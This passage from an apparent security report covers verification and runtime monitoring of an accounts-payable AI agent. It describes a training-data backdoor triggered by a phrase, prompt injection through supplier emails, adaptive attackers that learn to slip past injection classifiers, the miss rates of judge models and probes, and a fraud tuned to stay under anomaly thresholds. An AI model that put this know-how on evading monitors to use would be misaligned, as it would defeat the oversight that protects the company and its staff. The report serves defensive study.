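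Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope. Attestation is therefore good evidence that a remote intruder has not tampered with the system, but weaker evidence that a provider who owns the machines has not. A customer can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from particular processors in data centres known to be physically secure, but must still trust whoever guards those data centres.

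#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in hardware with mathematics. The provider attaches to an answer a proof that a particular model computes this output from this input, without revealing the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main steps in such systems:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short fingerprint that ties the provider to those weights and no others.
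2. For each request, the provider expresses the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime.
3. Most of the calculation consists of matrix multiplications, in which every entry is a long sum. The provider proves these with the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about 2^*n* terms to *n* short rounds. A sum of about a million terms needs 20 rounds. Each round includes a random challenge, so a false claim almost certainly fails.
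4. Some functions are awkward to write as equations. For these, the provider proves that every pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.

The customer can check the proof in seconds or less, but making it is expensive. The equations may use numbers 256 bits wide where AI chips normally use 8 or 16, and the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the network. Xia and colleagues collected the costs that developers report:

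| System | Model | Reported cost of proving | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per inference | Processor only |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Up to 174 tokens per minute | Processor only |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Up to 86 tokens per minute | Processor only |
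| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second | One H100 GPU |

These systems differ in security level, precision and input length, so the rows are not directly comparable. Attestable's figure is remarkable because it implies about one-twentieth of zkLLM's time per token for a model more than twice the size, but it comes from a vendor blog post that was not peer reviewed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a less favorable figure for FlashProve, another efficient system, whose proving time per GPU is roughly 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment on eight H100s takes to process the input.

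Most full proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one that produces the answer. Providers run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results, while the proof covers a version converted to whole numbers. The two can diverge on long texts or when two tokens are almost equally likely, as Song points out, and an honest provider then can't prove its own answer.

Faster protocols check only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and opens only those along a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof, while the lighter protocol committed to the values in 5.8 milliseconds. Its proofs are larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and they disclose the weights on the path.

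Song's protocol keeps the weights secret and allows for normal rounding, but it checks only a random sample of the calculation. With the default 315 samples, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Reducing that to a tenth of the work takes 2,073 samples and makes proving require about 6.6 times as much computation. The default may be acceptable for catching a provider who substitutes a cheaper model for the whole answer, because then every part of the calculation is wrong.

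Even a complete proof covers only the calculation, so it would also hold for a tool call that a hostile email caused.

#### Recomputation

A customer or auditor who has the weights can check an output by running the model again, but the new output may differ even if nobody cheated. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, and the order depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different outputs across 1,000 runs on the same input, even though it always chose the most probable token.

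Token-DiFR allows for rounding errors. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier can reproduce this noise if it has the seed, the number used to generate it. The verifier runs the provider's finished text through a trusted copy of the model and, at each position, subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total. The difference is zero when both choose the same token, as they did for over 98 percent of tokens. When rounding causes a disagreement, the difference is usually small. Many large differences suggest that the provider used another model or setting.

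Tests on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters detected quantization to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and the basic method sometimes missed the smallest ones when the provider and verifier used different hardware. The method adds no overhead for the provider. The verifier checks the text in a single pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

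A variant compares compressed copies of the model's internal activations and needs only two tokens to detect the same quantization. It shows only that the provider ran the right model over the text at some point, because a provider could produce the text some other way and compute the activations afterwards.

An auditor can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to a small record of each answer, about a kilobyte per token or less, and must prove an answer only if someone selects it for an audit. If a provider cheats on 10 percent of requests, 50 random audits will miss it only 0.5 percent of the time (0.9^50). Random audits therefore work well against cost-cutting, but they would probably miss an insider who interferes with a single large payment, so the company should always audit its most valuable payments.

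#### What a customer can check alone

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of rented models, including 50 defences. It found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without that provider's cooperation. Customers can still run a statistical test called model equality testing, which compares many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model. The method is by Gao and colleagues and is described by Karvonen and colleagues.

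Without a trusted copy, the company could save a set of answers when it approves the accounts agent and compare them with new answers every month. A significant difference would show that something had changed, but not whether it was the model, its precision or a hidden prompt. The company also couldn't tell whether the provider was running the advertised model when the original answers were saved.

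### The model has a behavioural property

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification for every input in a defined range. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that such proofs are possible in principle for neural networks because a network follows an exact sequence of operations, even though nobody writes it line by line. Suppose the accounts agent uses a small network to recognise scanned invoices. A specification might require the network to give the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1 percent. A verifier calculates the range of values that each layer can produce from those images. If no combination of values within the final range gives a different answer, the network meets the specification.

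These ranges become looser with every layer, and splitting them into smaller cases takes time. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that verifiers run out of time or become too imprecise beyond roughly 10 million parameters. Even a small language model of 7 billion parameters is 700 times that size. Researchers are trying to spread the work over many processors, as in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), but this does not solve the problem of specifying the inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 texts of just 20 tokens, so nobody can test them all.

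#### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network layer by layer. The developer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes the network's most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *pA* be the probability of the most common answer and *pB* that of the runner-up. The most common answer then stays the same for any change to the input whose total length is less than

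R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Here, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input.

For σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(*pA*) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(*pB*) is about −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The formula follows from the worst case, in which a change of length *r* lowers Φ⁻¹(*pA*) by *r*/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(*pB*) by the same amount. At *r* = 0.64, *r*/σ is 1.28, which brings both probabilities to 0.5, so the runner-up could tie with the top answer. The developer has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen statistical confidence, and each answer requires many runs of the network.

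A radius of 0.64 is small. In an image of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers changing every pixel by up to 0.0064. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, which falls outside the guarantee.

Rewritten prompts are even harder to cover. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and a developer can add noise to these. But an attacker replaces whole words, which may change the numbers by much more than the radius allows. Adding a paragraph also changes the number of tokens, and the formula doesn't define a distance between inputs of different lengths. Numerical distance also doesn't reliably reflect differences in meaning. For example, "pay the old account" and "pay the new account" differ by one word but send the money to different people.

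Developers could instead train a model so that small changes to any input cannot cause large changes in its output. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* reports that this reduces accuracy and guarantees robustness only to tiny input changes. For a large agent, test results are the realistic substitute for a proof. CoSAI suggests that developers sign their results so that nobody can alter them or attach them to a different model. The signature proves who reported the results, but the company still has to repeat the test to know that they are correct.

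### The policy says what the user meant

A reference monitor outside the model can enforce a formal policy reliably, but people usually give instructions in ordinary language. Suppose the finance director writes, "Pay approved suppliers automatically, but ask me about unusual amounts." A developer, or more often a language model, might translate this as:

```
if supplier.status == "approved" and amount <= 10000:
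    allow payment
else:
    ask finance_director
```

If a supplier that normally charges €200 sends an invoice for €9,000, the policy allows the payment, although the director would surely call it unusual. The translation is too loose in this case. It is too strict for another supplier, which charges €12,000 every month for rent, because the policy requires the director's approval each time.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives mutual entailment as a criterion for a correct translation. The original instruction and the formal policy must agree on every authorization decision in every situation the deployed agent can reach. The policy above would have to allow every payment the director would allow and stop or refer all others.

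A program can prove that this policy never allows an automatic payment above €10,000, because both the policy and the limit are exact. It can't prove that the policy matches "unusual amounts", because that phrase has no exact meaning. A person or a language model has to judge each case, and either can be wrong, so this check remains probabilistic even when the monitor that enforces the policy is completely predictable.

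Testing can limit the uncertainty. If the director reviews 300 randomly chosen payments and agrees with the policy on all of them, the company can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than 1 percent of similar payments (0.99^300 is about 5 percent). At 300 invoices a day, that still allows for almost three wrong decisions daily. The result is also weak evidence about unusual situations that an attacker creates.

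The paper identifies three research problems. The policy needs definitions for the terms in the instruction, such as what counts as an approved supplier. Restricting how people write instructions and policies might make comparisons more reliable. Translators should also come with a limit on how far their policies can depart from the instruction. Existing translators typically have no such limit because they rely on a language model whose output nobody validates.

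These problems are easier to solve for an agent with a narrow job. The director could define an "unusual" invoice as one more than 20 percent above the supplier's average for the past year. The translation is then simple to check, and the director can use a few past invoices to judge whether the rule is sensible. For an assistant instructed "don't share anything sensitive", there is no comparable definition of "sensitive".

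### A signed and attested model with a backdoor

Suppose an attacker slips several hundred fake invoices into the data a developer uses to fine-tune a model for accounting. The model learns to treat any account number as verified when the invoice contains a certain odd phrase. This is a backdoor, a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The developer signs and publishes the weights without noticing the backdoor.

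The accounts agent now runs this model, and every check succeeds. The hashes match because nobody has altered the files since the developer signed them. Attestation confirms that the approved software loaded the approved weights, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the output came from them. Recomputation would give the same result because the trusted copy has the same backdoor. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the phrase that triggers the backdoor, and the model is far too large for formal verification.

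Even for a small network, a proof about the model's design would not rule out a backdoor added later by a malicious compiler. The compiler is the software that converts a model into the form that runs on a particular chip, and *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes attacks on it. The company would therefore also need evidence about the compiler and the converted model.

Evidence about training can rule out some explanations. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends storing a dataset's hash in a signed record, which makes later changes to the data detectable. Checking the hash would detect fake invoices that an attacker added after the developer approved and signed the data, but not invoices that were already there, because the hash would match the poisoned data.

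The developer can also sign a statement that a model came from a particular process and data. Signing the model both at the end of training and at publication would reveal whether it was swapped in between. But the buyer has to trust the developer's statement about the process.

A zero-knowledge proof of training reduces the need for that trust by showing that every step used the committed data and weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step for a small adapter, a set of extra weights trained while the main model stays unchanged. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. Xia and colleagues report that the VeriLoRA system needs 122 to 249 seconds per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, which comes to two to four weeks for 10,000 steps. Such a proof rules out secret extra data and skipped steps, but a model trained exactly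 as declared on poisoned invoices would still pass.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses an approach that needs less computation, and the amount does not depend on the number of training steps. The developer proves that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. Generating the proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. A backdoored model can still score well unless the auditor's inputs happen to include the trigger.

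Proofs that a model was trained with differential privacy may help most directly. In this kind of training, the developer limits how much each example can change the model and adds noise, so an attacker would probably need more fake invoices to plant the same backdoor. Xia and colleagues list one such proof system, VeriDP, but it has only handled models with up to 11.2 million parameters.

Evidence about training is more useful once someone discovers the backdoor, because investigators can then trace the model to the poisoned data and look for other models that used it. Sharif proposes a continuous chain of signatures from training data to individual outputs. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an internet standard. With or without such a chain, the company should rely on limits outside the model, which apply whatever phrase the invoice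 contains.

### A baseline to compare with and return to

Verification supports resilience mainly by providing a known baseline, which the continuous checks recommended by the Coalition for Secure AI depend on. For the accounts agent, the company could record hashes of the harness, system prompt, tool descriptions, payment policy and, if it has them, the weights. It could then set the harness to start only if every component matches the approved version.

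After the bank-account fraud, staff could compare the running agent with these records. If everything matched, they could rule out tampering with the recorded components and examine the emails, the register and the agent's notes. A fixed hash is less useful for the register and notes because they legitimately change every day. For these, staff need a history of who changed each entry and why, which depends on the logs also used for runtime detection.

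The same hashes help with recovery, since staff can use them to confirm that the copy they restore is exactly the one the company approved. But that copy may still be unsafe. If the approved model contained the backdoor, the restored copy would too, and the company would need a version from before the poisoned training or a different model.

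## Runtime threat detection

An agent that matches every approved hash can still read a malicious email later, so the company also has to monitor it while it runs. A detector estimates the likelihood that something is wrong, usually as a score, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A reference monitor, by contrast, applies an exact rule and always gives the same answer for the same input.

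A harness may block whatever a detector flags, but the block is then only as reliable as the detector's estimate. A detector's catch rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both rates.

### What to watch and what to log

Each signal shows a different part of an attack.

| Signal | What it can reveal about the accounts agent | What it can miss |
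|---|---|---|
| Incoming content | A hidden paragraph in a supplier's email | A false invoice that contains no instructions |
| Tool calls and their values | A call that changes an account number | A permitted call with a false value |
| Sequences of actions | A payment to an account that changed minutes earlier | Steps in separate sessions that the log doesn't connect |
| Identity and privilege changes | A new key, or new permission to edit the register | Misuse of permissions the agent already has |
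| Network traffic | Supplier prices going to an unknown address | Prices hidden in an ordinary reply |
| Memory writes | A saved note that a supplier has changed banks | A false note that looks like a true one |

Shahriar and colleagues found that most published defences act before the model processes its input, and that few monitor what happens afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that operators monitor both stages and compare what an agent reports with what independent systems record. If the accounts agent's daily summary mentions no supplier changes but the register shows one, staff should investigate.

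All of this depends on the log. When an agent changes an account number, a useful entry contains the time, the agent's identity, the clerk's request, the tool, the old and new numbers, and the email that supplied the new one. Staff can then use the email to find everything else the agent did after reading it. The joint guide warns that agents' logs are long and repetitive, and that some tools act outside the area an operator monitors.

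Logs also create a privacy risk because they can contain the personal data the company is trying to protect. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails with different access for different roles and separate retention periods for routine data and evidence. The accounts department could delete the full text of ordinary emails after a few months and keep the records of tool calls for years.

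### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents process 1,000,000 items a day, of which 100 carry attacks. A detector catches 95 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless items.

- It flags 95 of the 100 attacks.
- It also flags 0.5 percent of the 999,900 harmless items, or about 5,000.
- Staff receive about 5,095 alerts, of which 95, or 1.9 percent, are real.

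Reading the alerts would take about 170 hours a day at two minutes each. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alerts to be real.

The accounts agent has a smaller version of the same problem. If each of its 300 daily invoices involves ten tool results, the same detector raises about 15 false alarms a day. With one attack every 20 working days, a clerk would read about 300 false alarms for every real one. A detector's catch rate is therefore meaningful only alongside its false-alarm rate, which has to be very low.

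### Classifiers that screen incoming text

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on clean and malicious text. It scores each tool result before the agent reads it. If the score is high, the harness drops the result or stops the task.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen such classifiers on text that agents really handle. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, without running a model. The tool results contained no planted attacks, so every alert was a false alarm. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls and marked every result that had changed. The test also included BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code answers with injected instructions.

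The table shows seven of the classifiers. The false-alarm columns use each classifier's default threshold, and the catch rates use a threshold that produces 1 percent false alarms.

| Classifier | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks with a false alarm, AgentDojo | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
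| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A company choosing a detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which is among the worst on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks in Liu's main test. It gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a tool result that said only "Password updated." Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks used in τ-bench, as short prompts, but this didn't help it detect them in tool results. It caught 52.1 percent of the results containing those attacks and 55.8 percent of the results containing the others. The Horizon-Labs training data that Liu could check contained no attack text from the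 benchmarks, but the detector's developers had trained it on tool results with planted instructions.

Formatting also affects false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0 to 6.7 percent and its catch rate barely changed. False-alarm rates, unlike catch rates, were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks. The accounts department can measure false alarms with little effort by running a classifier on a month of its old emails and register lookups.

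Liu set the 1 percent threshold on the same harmless data used in the test, but a company has to choose its threshold in advance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested thresholds set on other data. With the most favourable of four sources, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 69 percent of hijacking attempts hidden in outside content, and the smaller version missed 97 percent.

#### When the attacker adapts

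All of Liu's attacks were static. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, used an attacker that learns from its successes:

1. A language model receives a list of earlier injections, ranked by how many user tasks each one hijacked.
2. It works out what kind of defence is probably active and why some injections failed.
3. It writes a new injection, which the researchers try on the agent and add to the list.

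The adaptive attacker gets six rounds and never sees the defence itself. Against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every static attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 28.0 percent of cases. With ProtectAI, the success rate rose from 7.2 percent for static attacks to 15.4 percent for adaptive ones, and with DataFilter, which removes suspicious text, it rose from 12.6 to 33.4 percent. Without any defence, adaptive attacks succeeded in 52.4 percent of cases, so all three filters still helped. But on every model, PIGuard and ProtectAI also caused the agent to complete a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks.

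The filters were least effective when the user let outside content determine the agent's actions. With PIGuard as the filter, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3 percent of cases when the user had specified the whole task and in 54.2 percent when the request was open-ended, such as "do everything on my to-do list". An attacker can write a malicious request as an ordinary item on that list, which leaves a classifier that looks for suspicious commands with little to detect.

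Rules that restrict an agent's actions held up better. Against Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy, the same attacker succeeded in 7.7 percent of cases, and the policy lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. However, the attacker didn't know the policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that only tests with a strong attacker who knows the policy can show whether rule-based monitors are as secure as they seem.

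### Probes on internal activations

A probe reads the model's internal activations instead of the text. For activations *h*, a simple linear probe calculates

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the score is high just after the model has read an injection. The calculation is cheap because the model produces the activations anyway. A company that rents a closed model has no access to them, but *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) suggests running a small open model over the same text and probing that instead.

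Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random attacked item higher than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes in the study on hidden states had AUROCs between 0.956 and 1.000 under two kinds of adaptive attack, without retraining.

One reason for caution is that a probe may learn something other than the injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that simple statistics about a conversation, mostly the position of the text, scored 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard evaluation. Probes for agents that work over several turns score 0.93 to 0.98, which is hardly better. If the attacks in the training data tend to come late in a conversation, the probe may raise an alert whenever the accounts agent has a long conversation.

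A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a good catch rate when false alarms are rare. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a Llama-3.1-8B probe on kinds of data absent from its training. The probe caught 87.9 percent of attacks on agents at a false alarm rate of 3 percent, but only 24.3 percent at a rate of 0.4 percent. Liu found that giving the classifier Sheltron the user's request raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 but more than halved its catch rate at 1 percent false alarms.

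A probe is therefore more useful for initial screening than for making the final decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that screens everything the company's coding agent reads from files, web pages and other tools. When a result looks suspicious, the harness still passes it on, but adds a warning to focus on the user's request. A false alarm does little harm, but a misled model may ignore the warning.

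### A second model that judges actions

Auto mode also uses another language model to check the agent's actions before they run, except edits inside the project folder and actions that only read data. This model first outputs a single token to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the result is to block, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Most actions pass the first check, so they are delayed only briefly.

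The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. A hijacked agent therefore can't justify its actions to the judge, and hidden text in an email never reaches it. If the accounts agent had such a judge and the clerk asked only for the day's invoices, a call to change a bank account would stand out because nobody requested it. If the clerk had also asked for updated supplier details, the same call would look legitimate, and the judge would have no way to detect that the new account number came from a stranger.

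Anthropic tested the judge on its employees' tool calls, on dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stage | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Missed, 52 real dangerous actions | Missed, 1,000 artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Because the test included only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

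The slower stage removed about 95 percent of the false alarms and lost about 11 percent of the correct ones. If a second check did equally well on the 5,095 alerts in the earlier example, about 320 would remain, 84 of them real. Staff would then find a real attack in roughly one alert out of four instead of one in 54. The ratios would differ with other data, but the calculation shows why developers combine a fast filter with a slower check.

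#### Judges and human approvers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an error rate for human approvers, which the official guides lack. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, and the judge blocked 89 percent of them. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

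The comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the decline within sessions supports the Coalition for Secure AI's warning about control fatigue. Such fatigue is probably less of a problem for a clerk who sees ten requests a day and phones each supplier than for a programmer who sees a hundred.

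Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked the judge by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the judge, whose miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across the shared attacks and a set Anthropic had never seen. This is evidence that the judge improved generally, but it does not establish how the new version would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

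Harder cases give worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary summary, describes a test with 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how much an action would affect and how risky its setting was. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 actions (81 percent) that exceeded the agent's authority and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 others. The miss rate was lower, at 70.3 percent, for the types of action that the judge reviews. Some harmful actions apparently bypassed the judge, so complete mediation matters for detectors as well as for reference monitors.

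### Departures from a baseline

Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. The operator records normal behaviour for a while, summarises it and flags large departures. A simple measure is the number of standard deviations between a new value *x* and the average μ:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

If the packaging supplier's invoices average €4,000 with a standard deviation of €400, an invoice for €6,000 has a *z* of 5 and is worth checking. The invoice in the bank-account fraud, at €4,100, has a *z* of only 0.25 because its amount was not unusual. A better feature would be the time between the first appearance of an account number and the first payment to it. This might be several weeks for honest suppliers, but it is a few hours for the thief.

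The designer therefore has to guess which measurements an attack will disturb. The baseline can also be wrong if the operator recorded it during an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend behavioural baselines, but warn that an attacker using a trusted agent's identity can evade models tuned to normal behaviour until something clearly abnormal happens. They also suggest comparing an agent's current goals with an approved list before it acts. This is easier for an agent that only pays invoices than for a general assistant.

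### Checking a property over a trace

A trace is the ordered record of what an agent did. Runtime verification checks a trace against an exact property as events arrive. For the accounts agent, a suitable property is that every payment goes to an account that a clerk has confirmed by phone, with no change to a different account since then:

```
always, for every supplier s and account a:
  pay(s, a)  implies
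    (no change(s, b) with b different from a)  since  confirm(s, a)
```

The expression "X since Y" means that Y happened at some point and X has held ever since. When the company first adds a supplier, a clerk checks the account on the signed contract, which produces the first `confirm` event. In the fraud, the trace would look like this:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | confirm(packaging, old account) | The old account is confirmed |
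| 9:12 today | The agent reads the email | No effect on the property |
| 9:13 today | change(packaging, new account) | The old account's confirmation lapses |
| 9:14 today | pay(packaging, new account) | Violation, because nobody confirmed the new account |

The program needs to store only one confirmed account per supplier, and the wording of the attacker's email doesn't matter. But the `confirm` events must come from a system the agent can't write to, or a misled agent could record a phone call that never took place.

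Tools such as AgentSpec and Progent check each call or message in isolation, according to *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026). In the fraud, both the register edit and the payment could pass such a check if the agent had permission for each. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes writing rules in metric first-order temporal logic, a language that can refer to particular suppliers, accounts and time limits, and checking them with an existing program. The paper applies this method to recorded runs, including about 36,700 from AgentDojo and 483 chains of attack steps from the STAC collection. Testing on recorded runs needs few resources, but the runs can't include an attacker who responds to the monitor.

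The same property can be used for detection or enforcement. A program that checks the log after the payment joins the batch detects a violation, while a harness that checks before running the call prevents one, acting as a reference monitor with memory. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one specification language for both. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies its rules while the model is writing a call, so the model can't produce a forbidden one, and reports 100 percent conformance on several benchmarks. Conformance means only that the agent obeyed the written rules, which may not cover every harmful action.

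### What to do after an alert

If a clerk takes 15 minutes to open an alert, an agent that acts every five seconds will have taken 180 actions in that time. The first response therefore has to be automatic. The joint guide recommends rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. It also recommends rate limits, which leave less time for damage to spread.

| Response | Effect | Cost of a false alarm | What remains |
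|---|---|---|---|
| Block | One tool call doesn't run | Usually one retry | The agent can try another route |
| Pause | The agent waits for a person | Invoices wait too | Calls it has already sent |
| Reduce permissions | The agent can read but not edit or pay | Clerks take over some work | Information it has already read |
| Revoke credentials | Other services reject its keys | All its work stops | Sessions that services don't check again |
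| Isolate | The agent loses contact with networks and other agents | Connected work may stop as well | Money and data that have already left |

Revocation works only if services check the agent's rights at every request. The joint guide warns about services that check once at start-up and then rely on the stored result. Credentials that expire within minutes limit this problem, because the agent soon has to ask for new ones.

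The strength of the response should depend on the quality of the evidence. With only 1.9 percent of alerts real, a company that revoked credentials after every alert would needlessly shut down its agents thousands of times a day. An attacker could also trigger alarms to stop payments. A company might therefore only email a clerk after a classifier's alert. If a payment violated the payment property, the company could hold that payment, lock the supplier's register entry and send the rest of the batch as usual.

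Auto mode responds more strongly as blocks accumulate. After a block, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person must step in, and the program ends if nobody is available. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but it also gives a hijacked agent several attempts.

The person who takes over must be able to act on the alert. Jenkins and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. If a clerk receives an alert at 4:00 but needs a manager's permission to hold the payment batch, the money may leave at 4:30 before the clerk gets it. Replies to suppliers go out immediately, so even a clerk with full authority would be too late to stop them. These emails have to be checked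 before the agent sends them.

### A slow attack in which every action looks normal

Suppose again that the company accepts invoices up to 5 percent above the order to cover freight. Real freight averages 1 percent of the order, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A dishonest supplier sends 20 invoices a month for orders of €5,000 each and charges 4 percent for freight on every one, which is €150 more than the average.

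The emails contain no instructions, so a classifier or probe has nothing to detect. The agent is paying invoices as the clerk asked, so a judge would not flag it. The money goes to a confirmed account, so the payment property holds. A freight charge of 4 percent is 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If freight charges are normally distributed, about 7 percent of honest invoices have a charge at least that high, so with 300 invoices a day, an alarm set at this level would go off about 20 times a day.

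The pattern appears only when the company looks at the invoices together. The average of *n* invoices varies √*n* times less than a single invoice. After 20 invoices, the supplier's average is 6.7 standard errors above normal, which is very unlikely to be chance. An alarm set at four standard errors would go off after about eight invoices, by which time the company would have lost about €1,200.

The supplier could steal more in total by overcharging less on each invoice. If it added only half a percentage point, or €25 per invoice, it would stay below the same alarm threshold for about 256 invoices, or almost 13 months, and collect €6,400. In general, halving the extra charge quadruples the number of invoices before the alarm and doubles the total loss. If the calculation restarts every month, the alarm will probably never go off. If the baseline is continually updated, the inflated charges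 gradually become part of it.

A formal property could instead limit each supplier's total freight over 90 days to 2 percent of its orders. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, points out that the simplest temporal logics can't add up numbers over a period. They therefore can't express this limit, but a richer logic or ordinary accounting software can. The limit caps the loss but doesn't detect dishonesty, since a dishonest supplier who stays at 1.9 percent never breaks it.

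These calculations assume that freight costs are stable and that each supplier has one identity. A rise in fuel prices would set off alarms for many honest suppliers at once, and a thief with five supplier accounts could spread the extra charges among them. Longer logs make the estimates more precise, but they can't show what the freight really cost. To find that out, someone has to compare a sample of invoices with the carriers' receipts, which neither the supplier nor the agent can change.

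## Secure updates and recovery

Once staff have confirmed an attack, they have to fix the vulnerability the attacker used and repair the damage. Both involve changing the deployed agent, so the company needs a way to change it that attackers can't use.

### What changes in a deployed agent

At least eight parts of the accounts-payable agent can change after launch, including its Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers and its skills. MCP is a standard that many agents use to reach their tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through MCP, and it may run on the company's own machine or on the server publisher's. A skill is a text file, sometimes with code attached, that tells an agent how to do a certain kind of task.

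| Part | Who can change it | How a change arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, or the provider of a rented model | A new file, or a switch on the provider's servers |
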